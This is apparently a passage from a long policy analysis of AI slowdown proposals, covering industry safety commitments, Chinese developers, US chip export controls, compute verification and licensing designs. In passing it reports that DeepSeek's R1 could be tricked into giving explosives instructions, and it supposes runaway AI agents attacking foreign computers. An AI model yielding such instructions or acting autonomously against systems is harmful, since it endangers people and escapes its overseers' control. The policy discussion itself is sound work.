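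OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Anthropic said the code would advance transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, expose trade secrets and depart from existing copyright law. Mistral was among the first to sign, although Mensch had joined other European executives that month in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act by two years. Mistral can evidently accept safety rules when a public authority writes them and its American competitors have to follow them too.

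xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. This fits Musk's record of backing safety bills while fighting disclosure of training data.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta was then the best-known American developer of open-weight models. The code's safety chapter requires companies to keep monitoring a model's risks after release, which is harder when other people run their own copies.

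The code makes one allowance for open weights. Signatories must protect their most capable models from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. It also means that when one company releases a very strong open model, the code no longer requires its competitors to protect their weaker ones.

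## Chinese developers

Chinese developers could undermine any slowdown that left them out, but they have said much less than their American competitors about how the world should govern AI. None appears to have published anything as detailed as Altman's plan for an international forum or Amodei's outline of a law. Their leaders mostly talk about chips, open models and the path to AGI, and leave diplomacy to the government.

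### What the companies say about risk

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, has probably said the most about the dangers. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, sent staff a letter about a two-year plan called "Touch High". According to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), the plan concentrates the company's resources on long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, "full self-training" and safety governance. Tang uses "self-training" to mean AI that writes its own training code, produces the data, runs the experiments and uses the results to design the next round. This is very close to the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to limit.

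Tang proposes two safeguards: building ethics, social norms and the law into a model's training instead of adding filters afterwards, and spending on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its decisions. That would be a very large sum for safety research if Zhipu spent it.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Zhipu announced that it had raised about $5 billion in a share sale. *Anthropic呼吁放缓AI能力提升，奥尔特曼与马斯克罕见响应* (罗, 2026) reports that about 60% will pay for the next GLM models, full self-training and computing power, and 15% for business expansion, investments and possible acquisitions. These uses do not include safety research, but they cover only three quarters of the money. Zhipu almost certainly planned the sale before the essay appeared, so it was not a reply to Amodei.

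DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. The company's clearest statement on misuse is in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers admitted there that people could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability made such plans more workable. They added that anyone could retrain a public model to weaken its protections. Two months later, a DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, told a conference in Wuzhen that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should warn the public. Neither the paper nor the speech proposed an international rule.

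Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. His speech was about the computing power and investment needed to get there. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, promised in a July 2026 letter to take no pay until his company achieves AGI. According to 字母榜, the other promises in the letter concern shares for staff and a fund for open-source developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, seems to have said very little about catastrophic risk or international rules.

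*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives one possible reason for this. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules. The laboratories also understand AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. A company that expects AGI to be a capable worker has less reason to fear losing control than one that expects a superintelligence. But this explanation hardly fits Wu or Tang, who both want AI that improves itself.

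### Chips and open models

Chinese developers speak much more freely about American chip controls. Liang told the Chinese publication 暗涌 in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching the United States and cited the controls as a constraint, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). Asked about the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said even 20% was "very optimistic", according to Egypt Independent.

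These warnings are more believable because they were unflattering to the speakers' own companies. But Semafor also cites an analyst who thought the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and a pessimistic forecast would have helped their case.

In Shanghai, several people from the industry told Graylin and colleagues that the controls make Chinese AI less safe, because a lab short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. They argued that Washington would make more chips available if it really cared about safety. The claim about testing is plausible, since thorough tests of a large model use a lot of computing power, but a lab with more chips might use all of them to build a stronger model. The argument would be more convincing if a company promised to reserve a fixed share of any extra chips for safety and let outsiders check.

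Tang's position on open weights resembles Hugging Face's. In a memo that Bloomberg saw, he wrote that safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). He does not seem to have explained how oversight would work after strangers retrain a model, which is the problem DeepSeek's researchers raised.

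Chinese companies have commercial reasons for openness too. Graylin and colleagues report that AI text services earn little money in China, so developers increasingly depend on foreign customers. Open models attract those customers. Laboratory leaders also described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice.

In the same conversations, several people volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the IAEA and perhaps linked to the UN. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in 2023. But the people in these conversations were anonymous, so nobody can hold a company to the idea.

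### Commitments on paper

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, to define in it how much risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists, and Zhipu missed the deadline. Without a published threshold, they cannot tell whether Zhipu has kept the more important promise to stop.

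In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body close to the industry ministry. The companies promised to set up teams to manage risk, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and cannot do. These commitments cover far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul document, but they are less demanding because a company does not have to define a level of risk at which it would stop. Outsiders can read what a company publishes about its models but cannot see whether its safety team has enough staff or whether managers listen to it.

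The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "red lines", which a developer must never cross, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory also published tests of leading Chinese and American models. None of the models crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

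Outsiders can check this work better than either set of company pledges because the laboratory published its methods and results. But the framework does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek. In his part of the Shanghai report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand a competitor's model before release, or that its findings affect official approval. The laboratory also competes with the companies it would judge, as members of an industry-run standards body would.

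### Where the company ends and the state begins

China already requires approval before some models reach the public, a step American developers have mostly only discussed. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The technical standard requires companies to test their models with large sets of questions, many about political content, and a model must refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse. The rules exempt models not offered to the public, so they would not cover an accident during an internal test, like OpenAI's in July. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) adds that the reviews do not cover changes made after release.

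The government is paying more attention to other dangers. In September 2026 it published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The framework is guidance, and China still has no comprehensive AI law.

The state also has direct influence over the companies. It now owns part of DeepSeek, and Graylin and colleagues found that central and local governments want shares in start-ups, which often resist because state ownership could hurt them abroad. The government also responds to accusations against them. On 8 September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu of extracting capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026).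 China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. It had also responded to an earlier accusation against Moonshot, in a statement that CSET translated (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a Chinese company believes what it says when it agrees with its government. Its statements are more informative when its interests differ from the state's. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), officials have been discussing the risks of powerful models with Alibaba and other companies. One option was to restrict foreign access to the best models, though the officials had no plans for enforcement. Zhipu would lose foreign customers under such a restriction, and Tang wrote his memo in favour of openness shortly after news of the discussions appeared, so the memo looks like a real company position.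 But President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI less than a week later, so Tang may have been supporting one side of an argument inside the government.

Xi gave that speech at the Shanghai conference, where he presented the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier, and 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July. No major Western democracy joined. WAICO will be based in Shanghai, and Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. Neither Hajdari nor Graylin and colleagues mention WAICO having any power to inspect a developer or block a model.

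WAICO therefore has a different purpose from the authority OpenAI described in 2023. It resembles the part of Altman's 2026 forum that would share the technology with other countries, with China as host instead of the United States. Graylin thinks that Beijing wants to shape standards before the UN agrees on anything binding, but that WAICO's programme of training and access to computing power could fit well with the UN's. WAICO is a government project, and joining it does not commit Zhipu or Alibaba to anything.

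### The replies to the September essay

Chinese officials responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown within two days. On 14 September, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, report his remarks along with an editorial in the state-run *Global Times*, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry treated the essay as American policy, although Amodei was writing for himself and his company and the White House rejected much of what he wanted.

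Stan also relays the views of three Chinese researchers. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that the American companies were still adding computing power and releasing new models while calling for a slowdown. Other Chinese commentary was more open to the warning. 杨 thought that either the danger was real or those in the lead wanted to make their lead permanent, and that the cruellest possibility was both.

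All these replies came from officials, academics and journalists. The developers themselves seem to have left the public argument to them.

By December the objections were more specific. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, the head of a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of development, but he also called for mandatory incident reports. Gao's exception could cover some of the self-improving systems that worry Amodei, and perhaps some that Zhipu hopes to build.

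### Second place by agreement

The strongest Chinese objection is that a slowdown combined with chip controls would keep China permanently in second place. The News International reports that some analysts already regard the controls as a slowdown that the United States has imposed on China alone.

A simple model shows when the objection is strongest. Suppose China is behind by L months of normal American progress. American companies advance at a fraction s of their normal speed, and Chinese companies advance c times as fast as the Americans. After t months the gap is L + s(1 − c)t. If c is greater than 1, China catches up after L/(s(c − 1)) months. With a six-month gap and Chinese progress 25% faster, that takes two years at normal speed and four years if both sides move at half speed. Under a complete pause, s is zero, so Chinese progress stops too and China never catches up.

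If the controls hold China back so much that c is less than 1, the gap grows regardless, but a shared slowdown makes it grow more slowly. In that case China should object mainly to the controls.

The evidence on which case applies is mixed. Hajdari cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, down from a much larger gap in 2023. But Tang said in January that the real gap might be growing. Chinese companies also still train many of their best models on Nvidia chips rented abroad. Even if released models score similarly on tests, unreleased ones could differ.

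Amodei's own warning that a country with weaker AI could be helpless makes the objection harder to dismiss. A government that believed him would not agree to stay even a few months behind unless it trusted whoever was ahead not to use the advantage.

The objection applies only partly to Amodei's plan, because the first two steps would slow American companies while leaving Chinese ones free to catch up. It also doesn't show that the dangers are exaggerated, since a Chinese official could accept everything Amodei says about runaway agents and still refuse a deal that kept the current ranking in place. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, says Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set the standards, which neither Anthropic's coalition nor a US-led forum offers.

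## The dispute over China: cooperate first or keep the lead

OpenAI's head of global affairs wants China to belong to a US-led governing body from the start. Anthropic wants democracies to cut off China's supply of advanced chips first and negotiate once they are well ahead. But both companies have supported limits on chip sales, and both want governments to tell each other about serious incidents. They disagree about whether China should help write the rules or receive an offer later, when it is less able to refuse.

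Each view depends on several premises, and only some of them are factual.

| View | Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | Chinese developers would soon catch up if only democracies slowed down | Factual |
| Cooperate first | Each side could check that the other was complying | Factual, and engineers can test it |
| Cooperate first | China would keep a deal that it had helped to write | Forecast about Beijing |
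| Keep the lead | Chip controls slow Chinese developers substantially | Factual, but hard to separate from other causes |
| Keep the lead | China will concede more when it is further behind | Forecast about Beijing |
| Keep the lead | The United States would use a longer lead for safety work | Forecast about Washington |
| Keep the lead | A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of a hostile race | Partly a value judgement |

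How well the chip controls work matters to both views. If the controls work very well, Chinese developers cannot catch up quickly, and democracies could slow down for a long time without a deal. If the controls barely work, the United States will have little lead to use in negotiations.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Some estimates of the gap are in percentages and others are in months. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% by October, but China Daily is a state newspaper and its figure may come from different tests.

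These percentages can make China look closer than it is. Scores on most tests cannot go above 100, so they bunch together as models improve. Suppose the best American model rises from 90 to 96 and the best Chinese model from 80 to 93. The gap falls from ten points to three, but the Chinese model still makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

Estimates of the American lead in months are more useful for planning a slowdown. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware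 (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In late November 2026, Ahmed warned that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

Even a nine-month lead is shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants for safety work, so he would need either a larger lead or a deal with China.

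### What the chip controls have done so far

American export controls have covered AI chips for four years, and the gap between American and Chinese developers has narrowed in that time. This does not prove that the controls failed, because Chinese developers might have narrowed the gap faster with all the chips they wanted.

Some direct evidence suggests that the export controls hurt Chinese AI companies. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and had gone back to using Nvidia's. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Musk's xAI had about that many Nvidia chips in one data centre.

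But the early controls had large gaps. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The evidence from these years therefore shows how well controls with gaps work, but it is a much weaker guide to strict controls.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in November 2026 to close the rental loophole, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions.

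According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how many calculations the chips can do per second, adjusted for the precision of those calculations.

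Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 760 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a modest service or train a small model, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model.

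The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies operating there. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. A front company might still hide the real customer, because the rule depends on what the supplier knows. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their users, which should make the real customer harder to hide.

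Bessent said in November that the most advanced American chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought they were trying to develop their own chips and were "probably many years behind". If he is right, China is giving up computing power now to gain independence later. That would also make chips a weaker bargaining tool, because American negotiators can gain little by offering something China has decided not to rely on.

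### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia has opposed broad export controls for years. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, called them "a failure" in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% under the controls, and that they had given Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to improve faster. He wanted developers everywhere, including in China, to keep building on American hardware.

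The weak demand for H200s fits Huang's argument, but Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and might have steered companies towards domestic chips even without export controls. Huang and Anthropic could also both be right, since controls might hold China back until 2028 but leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. The early delay matters far more if powerful AI arrives in a year or two, as Amodei expects, but Huang's argument is stronger if it takes 15 years.

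Nvidia and Anthropic have opposing financial interests in this dispute. In 2025, Anthropic said people had smuggled chips in fake baby bumps and shipments of live lobsters, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". Tang reports that Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The affair makes Nvidia's claims about smuggling harder to trust, but it has no bearing on whether export controls help Huawei.

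### How each side could check the other

Neither side has much reason to trust a promise to slow down if the other can break it secretly. Most plans for checking that both sides comply start with chips, because frontier training needs many thousands of them.

1. Count new chips at the factory. A shared register would record each chip's serial number, buyer and destination. Manufacturers and sellers keep records of their own, but there is no international register.
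2. Find the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Governments have all these tools, but nobody has used them for a full count.
3. Check that chips stay where they should be. A chip can answer a coded signal from a server in a known place, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Nvidia developed optional software of this kind in 2025, but there is no international requirement to use it.
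4. Inspect data centres. Inspectors would match serial numbers to the register and compare the electricity supply with the declared number of chips. The methods are ordinary, but the United States and China have no agreement to admit each other's inspectors.
5. Distinguish training from everyday use. In training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data with each other, whereas answering users' questions usually requires much less of this. Devices that copy network traffic could reveal the difference. Engineers are still testing them for this purpose.
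6. Check the calculations. The developer would store a digital fingerprint of each piece of work. Inspectors would later pick some at random, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. For a training run, they would start from one saved version of the model and see whether the declared code and data produced the next. These checks exist only as research and pilots, and nobody has built a computer that both governments trust.
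7. Build the checks into the chips. Hardware that reported its own use and resisted tampering would make many visits unnecessary. It does not yet exist in a form that a treaty could rely on, so inspectors would need continuing physical access at first.

Random checks can be very effective. If 1% of the recorded work breaks the rules and inspectors repeat 300 randomly chosen pieces, the chance that they miss every violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But inspectors can sample only work done on chips they know about. A country that hid a data centre would pass every check on its other data centres, so finding the chips is more important than improving the tests.

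In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes a pilot that repeats calculations from a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo would profit from demand for such systems, so its optimism needs outside confirmation. Lucid Computing, a start-up that works alongside Amodo, has a more convincing arrangement, in which a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat Lucid's checks, and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

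The two countries would also have to trust the equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any and argued publicly against building remote "kill switches" into chips. American companies would probably not want Chinese inspectors near their models' weights. Amodo suggests that the two sides agree to check only a few narrow facts, such as whether a group of chips is being used for training, and keep everything else secret, including weights and customer data.

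Governments have settled disagreements about verification before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to check compliance. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods. AI training is much harder to detect than these tests, which took place at a few sites and shook the ground.

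### Three proposals from outside the companies

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a council initially made up of only the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Developers could not train any model with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and would need approval and monitoring above 10²². The higher limit is one hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so nobody could train a new frontier model, though people could keep using existing ones.

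The rule would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 of these chips could perform 10²² operations in under three weeks, but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The rule would therefore miss some small training runs but make a large secret one very slow.

Better algorithms could let developers do more with the same chips, so MIRI would also restrict research on them. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. These limits are the hardest part of the proposal to enforce, because a researcher can work out an idea without a data centre. They would also restrict scientists' freedom far more than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has proposed.

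MIRI agrees with Anthropic that controlling chips is essential, but wants China to help the United States deny chips to countries outside the agreement. It also expects a deal between the two countries to last longer than an American lead. It estimates that if the two stopped without enforcing a halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, which is roughly the extra time Amodei wants. But MIRI thinks making superintelligence safe could take decades, so it wants a worldwide halt. It acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for one.

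*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, takes a position between the two companies. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Export controls are the obvious way to throttle Chinese AI.

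This kind of threat works only if China can avoid the harm by agreeing. So the United States, unlike Anthropic, would have to be willing to relax some controls in return for a slowdown it could verify.

China might take the chips and then break the deal. Renting out computing power would be safer than selling chips, since the supplier can cut off access and inspectors can visit a data centre in a third country. The November rule restricts this kind of access, but the government could use the rule to bargain, by granting licences in stages as China met its commitments.

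Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, looks at the countries both approaches neglect. He argues that inspectors need access wherever the danger is, and that a coalition of democracies can count on access only to its own members. Many developing countries are very exposed to AI risks because they have weak hospitals and poor cyberdefences, yet Amodei includes them mainly as recipients of benefits. MIRI's council would have a similar problem, since two governments would set the rules for nearly two hundred countries.

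Ryan admits that wide participation does not guarantee effective checks. Countries spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that work on AI inspections should start early. The same history also supports starting with a small group, as MIRI proposes, because a large negotiation can fail when one powerful member withdraws.

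### What Washington and Beijing have done

Washington and Beijing began with how to warn each other about AI accidents, a smaller problem than slowing development. On 10 September 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss slowing AI development in their coming talks. Ten days later Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted more openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides left chip controls out of the talks. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global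 Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington that week. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But China's official list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI".

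The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If runaway American AI agents attacked Chinese computers, for example, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the US government had not ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has made clear which incidents would require a warning. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

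The hotline also depends on companies reporting their own accidents quickly, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Both sides must then be willing to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help later inspections, which would require the two sides to agree on what a test result means. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

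Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then described a weaker rule, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Nor have they announced any way to check compliance, which would be extremely difficult because software inside a weapon is much easier to hide than a data centre.

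Trump repeated in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI rules, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In October, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's report of his remarks (2026). Beijing therefore sounds closer to cooperating first, and Washington to keeping the lead. But supporting rules in general commits China to very little, and it does not appear to have offered to let American inspectors into its data centres.

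The talks do show that chip controls need not prevent all cooperation on safety. The United States tightened its controls the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders met anyway. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. So far, though, they have agreed only to things that require small concessions. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thinks easier subjects such as farm trade might build trust for harder ones. A slowdown would be much harder to agree on because each government would have to give up an advantage.

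### What would settle the dispute

The November rule will test whether strict controls work better than leaky ones. If Chinese developers go from several months behind to well over a year behind by 2028, Anthropic's plan will look much stronger. If they stay about six months behind despite renting far less computing power, the United States will need a deal for any long slowdown. Researchers should also track how much compute Chinese companies use for training, because the crackdown on distillation might widen the gap even if the chip rule does little.

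Governments could test verification sooner. Each country could choose one data centre and let the other's experts try out their equipment there, while a separate team tried to hide a training run from them. The models could be old ones with no secrets worth stealing. If the experts repeatedly missed the hidden run, a treaty would need different checks or less ambitious goals. If they caught it, finding undeclared data centres would be the main remaining technical problem.

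China's reaction to a growing gap would be harder to interpret. If China offered inspections as it fell further behind, that would support negotiating from strength. If it broke off the dialogue and spent more on chips, that would support an early offer of membership. But events will play out only once, and a change of leader or a crisis over Taiwan could explain either outcome.

How the United States would use a longer lead matters just as much. Anthropic's plan assumes it would slow down, but Trump has said that slowing down would help China catch up. If American companies gained six months and used them to build stronger models, the longer lead would not make AI any safer.

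Even with good evidence on all of this, people would still disagree about values. Someone who fears Chinese domination more than an accident may accept a dangerous race, while someone who fears an accident more may accept a deal that China could partly evade. Both could still support a trial inspection, which would not require either country to give up chips or slow down.

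## The dispute over licensing: who decides, and which companies gain

If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down, each government would still have to make its own companies comply. In the United States, someone would need the power to bar OpenAI or Google from releasing a finished model. The companies' leaders have proposed three kinds of authority for this. Critics such as David Sacks suspect that strict rules would mostly protect the companies already in the lead.

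### Three designs compared

| | Government agency (FAA model) | Industry-funded body (FINRA model) | International inspector (IAEA model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advocate | Amodei, June 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 | OpenAI's leaders, May 2023 |
| Who tests | The agency, or private evaluators that it authorises | The body's engineers, with help from federal agencies | International inspectors |
| Who can block a release | The government | Nobody at first, then the government if a model fails | OpenAI's version could limit deployment, but the real IAEA has no such power |
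| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers where private evaluators do the work | Mostly the developers | Member governments, if it copied the IAEA |
| What triggers review | Training compute above a threshold | High scores on tests of ability | Capability, or resources such as compute, above a threshold |
| How it would extend abroad | Countries recognise each other's approvals | Foreign developers must pass to sell in the United States | Each country signs a treaty and admits inspectors |

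The FAA model is the strictest because a company must satisfy the agency before it can sell anything. It works for aircraft partly because engineers agree on what counts as safe. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate that kind of rate for an AI model that might help make a pathogen. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found the same problem in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, because the blueprint's evaluations and audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". An agency without reliable tests would have to rely on its officials' judgement, and every developer would have a reason to lobby them.

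Who employs the testers also matters. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Private evaluators can have the same conflict of interest if the AI developer chooses and pays them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

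Hassabis's body would have some of this protection, because developers would pay the body instead of hiring their own reviewers. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October 2026 had much less. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would also let evaluators certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

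Anthropic's draft also reversed the burden of proof. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Giving a court this role has some appeal after the government froze Anthropic's models in June without any established procedure. But a judge would have to settle a technical dispute quickly, and a model that could help make a pathogen might not pose an "imminent" risk until someone was already using it. Amodei's November outline asked for a broader power to block models.

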